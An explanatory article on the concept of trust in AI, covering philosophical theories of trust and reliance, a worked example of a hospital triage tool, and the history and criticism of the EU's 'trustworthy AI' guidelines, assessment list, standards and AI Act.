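# Trust as a design criterion for AI systems, and the criticism that it has become a checklist item

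## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Researchers in psychology, philosophy, design and public policy study whether people trust artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whether they should, and what developers and governments should do about it. The European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and the phrase has since become the usual policy term for AI that meets a published list of requirements, such as robustness, transparency and accountability. Computer scientists try to build systems that people will trust, partly so that people will use them. Critics argue that "trustworthy" has become a label for approved properties, and that those who use it confuse people's trust in a system with whether the system deserves it. Some critics call the result ethics washing, the use of ethical language to appear responsible without changing conduct.

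Both sides use terms that predate the dispute. Philosophers distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on them well before anyone applied the distinction to chatbots, and most psychological studies of AI still draw on a model of trust from management research.

### Trusting someone to do something

Trust is an attitude. A person who trusts accepts being vulnerable to another party in some matter and expects that party not to fail them. Most philosophers treat trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B to do X. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, you might trust a neighbour to water your plants while you are away but not to look after your daughter. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) replaces the task X with a valued thing C. A trusts B with C, which B is then in a position to look after or to harm.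 This account can explain how a well-meaning person can still fail. In Baier's example, a babysitter who decides to repaint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, despite having goodwill, because nobody entrusted the babysitter with the walls.

A minority of philosophers think that plain two-place trust (A trusts B) is more basic. An infant trusts its mother without any task in mind, and hardly anyone would analyse love or friendship as a three-place relation. Whichever form is more basic, the three-place form suits AI better, because people meet AI systems as tools for particular jobs. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, want researchers to replace "Do people trust AI?" with "Trust which AI to do what?". They cite a global survey of 48,340 people in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall.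 A single figure like this hides differences between applications, since respondents trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI or AI for managing staff.

Trust also requires uncertainty. As Carolyn McLeod points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Trust*, if A had a guarantee that B would do X, A would not need to trust B. A must also have something to lose. Many philosophers add that A has to leave B some freedom of action. For example, if I trust you to drive straight home from work and then secretly follow your car the whole way, I have stopped trusting you. Milder precautions are compatible with trust. A parent can lend a teenager the car, buy extra insurance and still trust the teenager.

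### What trust adds to reliance

To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will work as expected, even without being certain that it will. People rely on chairs, alarm clocks and the weather. They also rely on one another, often without trust. Baier gives the example of a shop where somebody has poisoned the food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there, but they now rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, whereas before they trusted their fellow shoppers to mean them no harm.

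The difference between trust and reliance shows when things go wrong. Baier wrote that the trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. Had he slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but they could hardly have complained that he had let them down, since they were relying on his habit, not on his attitude towards them. Someone whose shelf gives way under a vase is in a similar position.

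This test works well for clear cases and less well for intermediate ones. Parents sometimes leave a teenager in charge of the house while half expecting trouble, hoping that being treated as responsible will make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and if the teenager throws a party anyway, "betrayed" seems too strong a word for what the parents should feel. Betrayal is also the wrong complaint when a trusted person fails purely by accident. Paul Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief that the other party will deliver, from a richer kind of trust, which is the only kind that can be betrayed. The possibility of betrayal is probably best treated as a mark of typical trust, not as a definition that covers every use of the word.

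Most philosophers accept that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", as Katherine Hawley puts it. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) illustrates this with a physician. Patients rely on the physician's medical training, much as they rely on a bus that always comes on time. They also expect the physician to act in their interest, which no one expects of a bus. Philosophers still disagree about what the extra factor is, and there are three main candidates.

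For Baier, to trust someone is to depend on their goodwill towards you, which is why betrayal hurts in a way that a broken clock does not. Two objections have somewhat weakened this account. We seem able to trust strangers to behave decently without supposing that they feel anything for us, and a confidence trickster relies heavily on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Karen Jones, who once held a version of the view, gave it up because "goodwill" covers too few cases if it means friendly feeling and explains nothing if it means any decent motive.

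Hawley proposed that trust depends on commitment rather than motives. Suppose you always bring too much lunch to work and I eat what is left over. I rely on you, but you have promised nothing, so I have no grounds to feel betrayed on the day you bring the right amount. I might have grounds if we had talked about tomorrow's lunch and how much I was looking forward to it. On this account, a trustworthy person does what they are committed to doing, for whatever reason. Andrew Kirton offers a counterexample in which a sailor is in the water after a shipwreck while the officers are fairly safe in lifeboats. The sailor trusts the navy rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, and feels betrayed when they keep to that commitment.

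The remaining candidate is responsiveness to being counted on. Jones, in later work, and Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit hold that a trustworthy person treats someone's dependence on them as a reason to act. This explains why trust can put pressure on people. But it requires the trusted party to know about the trust, and much everyday trust goes unnoticed. Passengers who fall asleep on a train, for example, are trusting neighbours who may never think about it.

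McLeod finds little consensus among philosophers, some of whom have concluded that trust is several things. Others hold what Jones calls risk-assessment views, on which trusting someone is just judging that the risk of relying on them is low. Critics usually object that this leaves no difference between trust and reliance. An engineer who uses "trust" to mean confidence in a system's performance has in effect adopted a risk-assessment view. Whether a machine could have goodwill, undertake a commitment or respond to being counted on is a separate question.

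### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Design research took its working model of trust from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) concerned workplaces where self-directed teams were replacing direct supervision, so colleagues had to depend on people they could not watch. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party" in the expectation that this party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. The last condition differs from the philosophers' view that close monitoring tends to drive out trust.

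Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust from related concepts, especially predictability. A boss who always "shoots the messenger" is predictable, which is why nobody wants to bring this boss bad news.

Earlier writers had explained why people trust by anything from one to ten characteristics of the other party. Mayer and colleagues reduced these to three, each of them a matter of how the person who trusts sees the other:

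- Ability is the set of skills and competencies that give someone influence in a particular domain. It does not carry over: a gifted analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the other seems to want to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. It involves some attachment to that person in particular.
- Integrity is the other's adherence to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. Consistency is not enough, since a person can be consistently selfish.

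Their example is an employee choosing a mentor. A manager might know the company well and deal honestly with everyone, yet have no particular attachment to this employee, who would then be wise to keep quiet about past mistakes. A kind mentor without ability could do damage by telling the wrong people about them. The factors can vary independently, and each is a matter of degree. Together with the employee's general propensity to trust, they determine how much the employee trusts the mentor. Whether the employee acts on that trust also depends on how risky the situation looks, and the outcome affects the next judgement.

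People who study and design technology had good reasons to adopt this model. Its three factors are few enough to put in a questionnaire or vary in an experiment. It separates the grounds of trust, trust itself and the resulting behaviour, so a researcher can ask where a new feature has its effect. Its emphasis on risk also suits the situation of people who depend on machines they cannot fully check. John Lee and Katrina See extended the model to automation and added the question of whether a person's trust matches what the system can do. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) adapted the factors for AI as ability, intention benevolence and process integrity.

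Applying the model to AI lost part of its meaning. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to parties whom the person who trusts perceives as acting "with volition", and it is at best an open question whether software qualifies. Benevolence has lost the most. Some researchers replaced it with the system's "purpose", and Everett and colleagues note that one questionnaire measures purpose by asking whether the system "is programmed specifically to complete this task", so a system built to defraud pensioners could score well. Peters and Visser (2023) also point out in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* that the model explains what makes people willing to rely on a system but offers little on how they spot reasons not to, which they must do to avoid misplaced reliance.

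### A hospital triage tool

Triage means sorting emergency patients by urgency when they arrive. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026) describes a tool that helps nurses do this in American emergency departments. The software uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, existing medical problems and means of arrival. From these it estimates the chances that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, will need emergency surgery within twelve hours, or will need admission. It converts the estimates into a recommended level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, which appears on the nurse's screen within seconds with a short explanation. The nurse may assign a different level.

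In the three-place form, the nurse (A) trusts the tool (B) to recommend the right level of urgency for incoming patients (X). The nurse is accountable for the decision, though most of the risk falls on the patient.

Trust, trustworthiness and perceived trustworthiness are different things. A nurse's trust in an AI tool is an attitude. The tool's trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify that attitude, whether or not the nurse has noticed them. Perceived trustworthiness is the nurse's estimate of those properties. Writers on AI do not use these terms consistently. Everett and colleagues found that work in AI ethics often treats trustworthiness as an objective attribute of a system, while much of the psychological literature, following Mayer and colleagues, uses the same word for the perception. Two researchers who both report that a feature "increases trustworthiness" may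 therefore have found different things.

People can misjudge trustworthiness in either direction, whether they are assessing other people or software. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without any medical qualification, and Durán and Pozzi think it very likely that the patients trusted her, since they had no way of knowing that she was unqualified. Durán and Pozzi also describe the opposite error, in which prejudice about gender or race leads people to doubt a speaker who deserves to be believed. People assess software using what *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) calls trustworthiness cues, meaning any information that can contribute to the assessment, including accuracy figures, explanations and documentation. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) treat building a trustworthy system and enabling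 people to assess it accurately as separate objectives, and a developer can achieve one without the other.

People can rely on a system without trusting it. A nurse with a full waiting room may accept the recommended level only because there is no time to do anything else. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, criticise software researchers who measure trust by how often programmers accept generated code. They observe that many programmers use AI assistants despite distrusting their accuracy.

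The triage tool's trustworthiness can depend on where it is used. The tool in the American study uses algorithms specific to each site. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* (2026) summarises research from Lebanon indicating that AI triage systems needed extensive adaptation to local diseases, language and ways of describing illness before their accuracy was acceptable. The invented cases below concern one hospital that could install either a version fitted to its own patients or a version from abroad that nobody has checked locally.

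| | Trustworthy: the locally fitted version, which ranks patients accurately | Not trustworthy: the unchecked version, which underrates some serious illnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses trust it | The tool recommends level 2 for a patient who looks fairly well. The nurse agrees, and a doctor sees the patient in time. | The tool recommends level 4 for a patient who needs intensive care. The nurse agrees, and the patient waits. |
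| Nurses do not trust it | The tool recommends level 2. The nurse suspects a false alarm and assigns level 4, so the patient waits despite a sound warning. | The tool recommends level 4. The nurse disregards it, examines the patient and assigns level 2. |

Training staff to have more confidence in the tool moves nurses from the lower row to the upper one. This helps patients if the hospital uses the locally fitted version, but harms them if it uses the unchecked version. Only work on the tool, or on how well it suits the hospital, changes which column applies.

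The table simplifies the concepts behind it. The same version of the tool may be trustworthy for adults with chest pain but not for small children, so it would belong in both columns on the same shift. The lower row combines nurses who distrust the tool with nurses who have formed no view of it, although McLeod treats distrust as more than the absence of trust. The upper left cell includes trust that is correct only by luck. A nurse who trusts the good version only because the screen looks professional would have trusted the bad version just as much, so this trust is unwarranted even though it does no harm in this hospital.

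## How trustworthy AI became an official goal and a list of requirements

In the late 2010s, governments needed a name for the kind of AI they wanted companies to build. Several names were already in use, but few policymakers used "trustworthy AI" before December 2018. Six years later, the term appeared in the titles of technical standards and in the first article of a European law.

### Rival names

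"Ethical AI" was one of the earliest and most popular terms. It generally meant AI in line with common moral values, although some people took it to mean a machine that itself behaves ethically, as a moral agent would. The phrase was vague enough for any company to use without saying which ethical demands its products met. "AI for good" usually described projects. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, built a platform around the phrase to apply AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

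Researchers tended to prefer "beneficial AI", a term from a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, held at Asilomar, California. By 2022, 5,720 people, including 1,797 AI and robotics researchers, had signed the conference's principles. "Responsible AI" referred more to the conduct of the people who develop and deploy a system. Some companies probably liked that term because it sounded more precise than terms that included the word "ethics".

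The term "trustworthy AI" was easy to understand, and from 2019 it had the further advantage of an official definition that set out what a system had to do. The timing also helped, since many governments were rushing to write their first AI strategies and could borrow a ready-made concept. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, could not trace who coined the phrase, but links its popularity to the first draft of a set of European guidelines. The term's familiarity was also a drawback, because readers could take "trustworthy" to describe a machine, the people behind it or merely the public's opinion of either.

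### The expert group

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked it to write ethics guidelines. The group had 52 members. In Loi's *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, a response to the group's draft, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch counted 24 members from business, 17 academics, 5 from civil society and 6 others, such as the EU's agency for fundamental rights. The members worked in 14 parallel working groups, and critics complained that the members had too little time to deliberate. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, later called trustworthy AI a marketing narrative.

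The group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018 and the final version on 8 April 2019, after a public consultation that drew more than 500 comments. The draft had two components (an ethical purpose and technical robustness), five principles and ten requirements, while the final version has three components, four principles and seven requirements. It dropped "do good" from the principles and made lawfulness a separate component. Loi had objected that the draft gave no procedure for resolving conflicts between principles. The final version has more on competing requirements, according to Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, so the consultation may have had some effect.

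### Three components, four principles, seven requirements

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) sets out three necessary components of trustworthy AI: it should be lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness is both technical and social, since even a well-meant system can do harm if it works badly or is poorly suited to its surroundings. For example, a triage tool could comply with every law and respect every patient's rights, but still leave people in the wrong queue because the software fails on busy nights. The document offers little guidance on the law itself and concentrates on the other two components.

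It then set out four ethical principles, which it grounded in fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The last of these means roughly that people can find out how a system works and why it reached a decision that affects them. From the principles the group derived seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: people know when they are dealing with AI, do not rely on it too heavily, and can intervene or stop it.
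- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, resists attack and has a fallback plan.
- Privacy and data governance: the developer protects personal data and looks after the quality of all data.
- Transparency: the developer can trace decisions, explain them and tell users about the system's limits.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the developer tests for bias, makes the system accessible and consults the people it affects.
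- Societal and environmental well-being: the developer considers energy use, jobs, skills and democracy.
- Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can seek redress.

The list covers much more than people usually consider when deciding whether to trust something. A nurse deciding whether to trust the triage tool to rank incoming patients mainly needs to know about its robustness and transparency. Its energy use matters for other reasons but doesn't affect whether the ranking is right. In the three-place form (A trusts B to do X), the requirements describe B but not A or X, so a system that meets them is closer to "acceptable, all things considered" than to "worthy of this nurse's trust for this job". The wider scope was reasonable because the group was writing for regulators and companies, whose decisions also affect people who never use the system.

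### Answering the questions on transparency

The guidelines included a trial list of questions for developers. The Commission piloted it in the second half of 2019, partly through fifty in-depth interviews with companies. In July 2020 the group published a revised version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). An organisation fills it in for its own system, preferably with a team that includes developers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will use the system.

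The transparency requirement is an example of how a principle became a list of questions. It is based on the principle of explicability, and the group divided it into traceability, explainability and communication, with thirteen questions in all. The table gives shortened versions of five, with invented answers that the developer of the triage tool might write.

| Question | Possible answer | What the answer leaves open |
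|---|---|---|
| Do you continuously assess the quality of the input data? | Yes. The software flags missing values and rejects impossible blood pressures. | Whether it catches a plausible reading that belongs to another patient |
| Can you trace which data led to a recommendation? | Yes. The software stores every entry it used, with the time. | Whether those entries were the ones that mattered |
| Did you explain the system's decisions to users? | Yes. A short explanation appears beside each recommended level. | Whether the explanation helps a nurse notice a wrong level |
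| Do you continuously survey users on whether they understand the decisions? | Yes, every three months. Most nurses say they do. | Whether they are right about that |
| Did you tell users about limitations, such as error rates? | Yes. The manual gives error rates from the hospitals where we tested the tool. | The error rate in this hospital |

Most of the thirteen questions can be answered yes or no, and most concern what the developer has done, not how well it worked. In some footnotes, the group indicates what would count as a good answer. For input data, the group suggests an automated check that measures missing values and detects faulty sensors. For explanations, it says an organisation whose developers never meet users should make sure users understand the system and should tell the developers about any misunderstandings.

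The developer of the unchecked version of the tool from abroad, which underrates some serious illnesses, could truthfully give all five answers. The assessment list has a question that would expose the problem under technical robustness, where the group asks whether the developer has taken steps to ensure that the data represent the environment where the system will operate. A hospital that read only the transparency answers would miss the problem.

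The transparency section also has more than one purpose. The group wants explanations so that people can contest decisions, and it also calls explainability "crucial for building and maintaining users' trust" and asks whether the developer has told users about the system's benefits. Elsewhere the group is more careful to keep trust in line with the facts. It asks whether the system could lead users to rely on it too much, and says in a footnote that users' confidence depends on how well their expectations match actual performance.

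The group states in a disclaimer that its members do not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. Organisations may also pick the questions that seem relevant and add their own. The European Commission's public page for the list, *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, calls it "an accessible and dynamic checklist", while critics use "checklist" as a complaint.

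### The OECD, NIST and ISO

The term spread quickly, but often without the seven requirements. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted principles for trustworthy AI that partly overlap with the European list. A month later the G20 countries endorsed "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". They referred to the OECD's principles and offered no definition of their own. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* now collects methods for making systems "fair, transparent, explainable, robust, secure and safe", and the European assessment list is one of its entries.

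American policy documents began to use the phrase "trustworthy AI" after the European draft appeared, although the timing alone does not show that it came from Brussels. The fullest American version is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It also lists seven characteristics, but not the same seven. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the others, and warns that strengthening one characteristic can weaken another. Human oversight and environmental well-being, which have their own headings in the European list, are not among the seven.

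The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), by contrast, defines trustworthiness in its AI vocabulary as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. This definition again refers to the people whose expectations count, and it adds a demand for evidence. But it doesn't specify what the expectations should be, so a system could satisfy it by meeting low ones.

*Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the British research network Responsible AI UK and a European industry association, finds broad agreement on principles such as fairness, transparency and human oversight, but no universally accepted definition of trustworthiness, which makes consistent evaluation difficult. A company could therefore call a product trustworthy under one scheme even though it falls short under another.

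### The AI Act and its missing standards

The EU's AI Act made part of the list binding. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. Article 1 says that one of the Act's purposes is to promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI. For high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, the Act requires risk management, good data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, which closely match several of the group's requirements. The Act mostly left environmental well-being to voluntary codes.

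The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. If a company follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the company meets the corresponding requirement. The standards bodies therefore decide much of what "trustworthy" means in practice.

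The standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked for them in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, some of which were due to apply in August 2026. The Council gave the change final approval at the end of June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, now apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws apply from 2 August 2028. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock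 and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says that the EU has only gained time.

By October 2026 one harmonised standard was in place, EN 18286, which covers how a company organises, documents and controls its development of AI (quality management). It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which announced the standard's publication in July, says "This standard changes everything" and describes it as part of the foundations for trustworthy AI. That description is generous, because a company can keep perfect paperwork and still build an inaccurate system, and accuracy, bias and robustness are covered by other standards.

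The "AI trustworthiness framework" series of standards is still in draft. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, lists three parts under development in July 2026, on logging, transparency and human oversight. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a fourth, on accuracy. CEN and CENELEC circulated the logging draft for comment in May, and the German standards institute took comments on the human oversight part until 7 October, as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows.

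The expert group's assessment list asked developers whether they had "adequate logging practices". The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), turns that question into requirements for identifying which events to log, storing the records and protecting them. It groups the events by purpose, so that a company records, for instance, events that help people analyse a hazardous situation and events that may indicate a substantial change to the system. An inspector could check whether a company meets these requirements far more easily than whether its logging is "adequate". Good logs would help a hospital find out afterwards why the triage tool put a patient at level 4, though they would not make the tool more accurate.

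On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies reach their decisions (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Commission had not requested any standards by October. It recommends a code of practice instead, but following it does not give a company a presumption of compliance.

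### Trust as a condition of adoption

The guidelines, the OECD principles and the Act share an economic argument. AI cannot deliver its benefits unless people use it, and people will not use it unless they trust it, so governments should ensure that it is trustworthy. The expert group warned in 2019 that if AI was not demonstrably trustworthy, people might adopt it more slowly and society might lose much of AI's potential benefits. A summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, *European Commission Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), compares this danger with the lack of trust that has historically affected aviation and nuclear power.

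Policymakers also saw a commercial opportunity. In 2019 the OECD spoke of turning trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". In the 2020 assessment list, the expert group argued for "responsible competitiveness" and hoped that European organisations would become global leaders in AI "worthy of our individual and collective trust". In January 2026 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, called for faster deployment of AI. Its *Apply AI Strategy* (2026) argues that while others compete to be fastest and biggest, "Europe must position reliability and trustworthiness as its defining strengths".

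Interface designers hear a similar argument about individual products. In *The Psychology Of Trust In AI*, a 2025 guide for designers, Yocco describes lawyers who filed court documents citing cases that an AI tool had made up. Yocco warns that after such a failure, people may refuse even to consider products with AI in them until someone restores their trust. The guide treats trust as something a team can measure and design for, and suggests tracking how often users correct the AI's output, check it elsewhere or switch the feature off. Yocco does not want designers to maximise trust, and condemns interfaces that make a flawed system look dependable. But the commercial motive remains. If users distrust a product because they fear for their jobs, Yocco might present this to management as a chance to build "deeper trust and long-term loyalty" by addressing the fear and adding features that support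 people's work.

These documents overstate the claim that people will not use what they do not trust. Baltes and colleagues observed that many programmers use AI assistants whose accuracy they distrust. Other people have no choice. For example, when a hospital buys a triage tool, a manager tells the nurses to use it, and the patients may never learn that it exists. Distrust can slow adoption where people are free to refuse, but the argument hardly applies to people who are not.

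Even where distrust does hold people back, the argument supports increasing trust, and improving the system is only one way to do that. Advertising or a reassuring interface might be cheaper. Defenders can reply that unearned trust does not last, because failures come to light and users leave. This is plausible for the lawyers, because a judge could look up the invented cases they cited. It is less plausible for the triage tool, because when a patient deteriorates after a long wait, the staff may blame the illness and go on trusting the tool.

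## The charge that trust has become a buzzword and a checklist

The value of a government's promise that AI will be trustworthy depends on what "trustworthy" means. Critics say that the published lists of what makes AI trustworthy are too vague to guide anyone, that nobody has explained why the items belong on them, and that companies work through them for show. These complaints often appear together, but a list can have one of these faults without the others. For example, a caretaker can sign a precise, well-explained fire-safety checklist without looking at the extinguishers.

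### Trust in a hundred guidelines

Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, examined how companies, governments and research institutes use the word "trustworthiness" in their ethics guidelines. She combined the samples from five earlier surveys with some newer documents, more than 120 in all, and had roughly 100 left after removing duplicates. She looked at what each document linked to the word rather than starting from a definition.

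The guideline writers nearly always treated trust as something good that they wanted to build, earn, increase and maintain. They rarely mentioned that people might stop trusting, and only a few warned against blind or excessive trust. Most wanted trust as a means to something else. In Australia's ethics framework, for example, officials wrote that AI could improve well-being and lift the economy, but that citizens would need to trust it first. Reinhardt agrees that trust is valuable only for what it leads to, and concludes that guideline writers should also discuss misplaced trust and useful distrust. Data & Society's *Trust Issues* (2025), an anthology from an American research institute, describes trust as something people contest and transfer from one object to another, and rejects the idea that it is a quantity that rises and falls.

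The writers disagreed about whose trust they wanted. Companies tended to mention customers and users, while other organisations wrote about the general public or, in healthcare, about doctors. They disagreed even more about what makes AI trustworthy, and no principle appeared in every document. Transparency, reliability, safety, accountability, privacy and fairness came up often, and one document added women's economic empowerment. Few writers mentioned who had developed a system or what data they had trained it on, although a cautious buyer might ask about these first.

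Other surveys found a similar spread. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) cites a review of 84 ethics documents in which 28 included trust as a principle, and 12 of those treated transparency as a key to fostering it. *Never trust, always verify* (2022) lists 33 keywords for trustworthy AI, drawn from guidance in about thirty places. They include "solidarity", "democracy", "bias" and "trustworthy" itself.

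Reinhardt's study establishes that readers learn very little about a system from the word "trustworthy" unless it refers to a particular list. But disagreement among a hundred documents does not show that any one of them is vague. Countries have different speed limits, and drivers in each country still know how fast they may go. Her sample also leans towards documents in English and predates the American NIST framework of 2023.

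### When two good things conflict

Reinhardt's main objection is that the word covers too much. The guideline writers seem to assume that a trustworthy system has every property that anyone considers good. She compares this to a "land of plenty", a mythical place where everything is always available. Developers have to give up some good properties to get others, and a word that stands for all of them doesn't help developers choose. Few guideline writers discussed such choices.

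Her example is the conflict between transparency and privacy, which the hospital triage tool can illustrate. Suppose a patient died after the tool recommended level 4, and an outside auditor wants to know whether it underrates older people with chest pain. For transparency, the hospital should keep every entry the software used and show it to the auditor. But those entries include the patient's age, sex, medical problems and means of arrival. In a small town, people could easily recognise a 93-year-old with kidney failure who came by helicopter, even with the name deleted. The hospital could protect patients better by replacing exact ages with broad bands and leaving out rare illnesses, but then the auditor might be unable to work out why the software chose level 4.

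The hospital could publish only totals, show full records to a single auditor who is bound to secrecy, or delete all records after a month. Each option gives up a different amount of transparency for a different amount of privacy. Telling the hospital to be trustworthy doesn't help it choose between them, because transparency and privacy are both on the list of what trustworthiness requires.

Reinhardt's claim that transparency and privacy conflict applies only to transparency and privacy "with regard to the same entity". The hospital can publish the software's error rates without exposing anyone's private information. It faces a conflict only because a full record of the decision also contains information about the patient.

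Loi, responding for AlgorithmWatch to the European draft of 2018, had already pointed out this conflict and several others. Full documentation may reveal trade secrets. It may also help people manipulate a system, which would be unfair to those who understand it less well. For example, a patient who knew how the triage tool ranked complaints could mention chest pain to see a doctor sooner.

Even a single item on the list can contain conflicts. The draft called for an even distribution of "positives and negatives", and Loi asked what this would mean for prisoners who apply for parole, since men and women reoffend at different rates. Suppose a court can predict perfectly who would reoffend, and that 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women would. If it releases everyone else, it frees 50 men and 80 women, so a man's chance of release is lower. The court could make the chances equal by freeing another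 30 men, but all 30 would reoffend. The judgement "safe to release" would then be correct for every woman released but for only 50 of the 80 men. Each outcome is fair in one sense and unfair in another, so the court cannot decide between them just by being required to be fair.

Without a way to settle conflicts between principles, a developer can follow whichever is cheaper and still call the product trustworthy. Users cannot tell which principles the developer set aside. Reinhardt mentions three possible remedies without choosing one: shortening the list, ranking its items, or giving up the word "trustworthy" for AI.

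All three options have drawbacks. Dropping privacy from the list would not stop patients from wanting it. A strict ranking lets any gain in a higher item outweigh any loss in a lower one, so a hospital that put transparency first would have to sacrifice its patients' privacy for slightly better records. Giving up the word would not resolve the conflict.

Most ethical codes contain principles that can conflict, so the objection is not enough to reject this one. Loi accepted that a fixed rule would be more controversial than a set of principles to weigh case by case, and asked for a procedure for weighing them. That request is modest and probably right. If a hospital records which option it chose, who decided and what it gave up, patients can at least challenge the choice.

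### Who trusts whom

AlgorithmWatch also asked what "trustworthy" added to "reliable" or "ethical", and why the expert group was writing a code for trustworthy AI rather than an ordinary ethical code. The draft didn't make clear whether people were supposed to trust the AI, the people behind it or both. It also ignored differences between the people doing the trusting, though an engineer who maintains a system may need different things from it than a member of the public who uses it. Loi asked for examples of AI that was not trustworthy, and raised a problem about updates. If a developer retrains the triage tool on new data, do the nurses still have reason to trust it, or must they assess it afresh as a different tool?

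The final guidelines addressed some of this, but they define "trustworthy" as lawful, ethical and robust, which makes it only a name for a combination of familiar properties. *Keep Trusting* defends the word because it can capture ethical aspects of a system's design and use that "reliable" leaves out. That is a good reason to use a broader term than "reliable", but "reliable and ethical" would also be broader.

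The phrase "trustworthy AI" can also have at least five meanings. The table applies each of them to the triage tool.

| What "trustworthy" might mean | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| People trust the tool to work properly and safely | Nurses expect it to fail on busy nights |
| The tool deserves the trust of those who use or encounter it | It underrates some serious illnesses, although nobody has noticed |
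| Those people see the tool as trustworthy | Nurses read the test results and doubt them |
| Those people experience it as trustworthy | Nurses accept the results but feel uneasy whenever they follow a recommendation |
| The tool deserves everyone's trust | It works well for adults but not for small children |

Some of these are claims about the tool and others are claims about what people think or feel. A company that has evidence for one claim can easily appear to have shown another. If it surveys nurses and finds that they like the tool, it can advertise "trustworthy AI" and, without lying, leave hospitals to assume that the tool ranks patients accurately.

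### Whether the European definition is clear enough

Defenders of the EU's approach can reply that its definition is unusually clear, because the expert group broke it down into questions developers can answer. Lawmakers and engineers have been able to build on the result. The guidelines are the basis of the AI Act's approach to trustworthiness, according to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), and engineering papers such as *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (2025) start from the seven requirements when trying to specify what a system must do.

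This is a good answer to anyone who says the European list is empty. Some items are still vague, but the standards bodies are gradually making them precise enough for an inspector to check. This vagueness is a practical problem that people can fix with enough work.

The reply is a weaker defence of the word itself. The G20 countries adopted the phrase "trustworthy AI" without a definition, and it becomes less informative the more often people repeat it without the list. The AI Act does not reserve the label for systems that qualify, whereas a farmer in the EU cannot lawfully sell carrots as "organic" without meeting the rules for organic production. Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, found that "trustworthiness" appears in only two of the Act's articles, one stating the Act's purpose and the other concerning voluntary codes of conduct.

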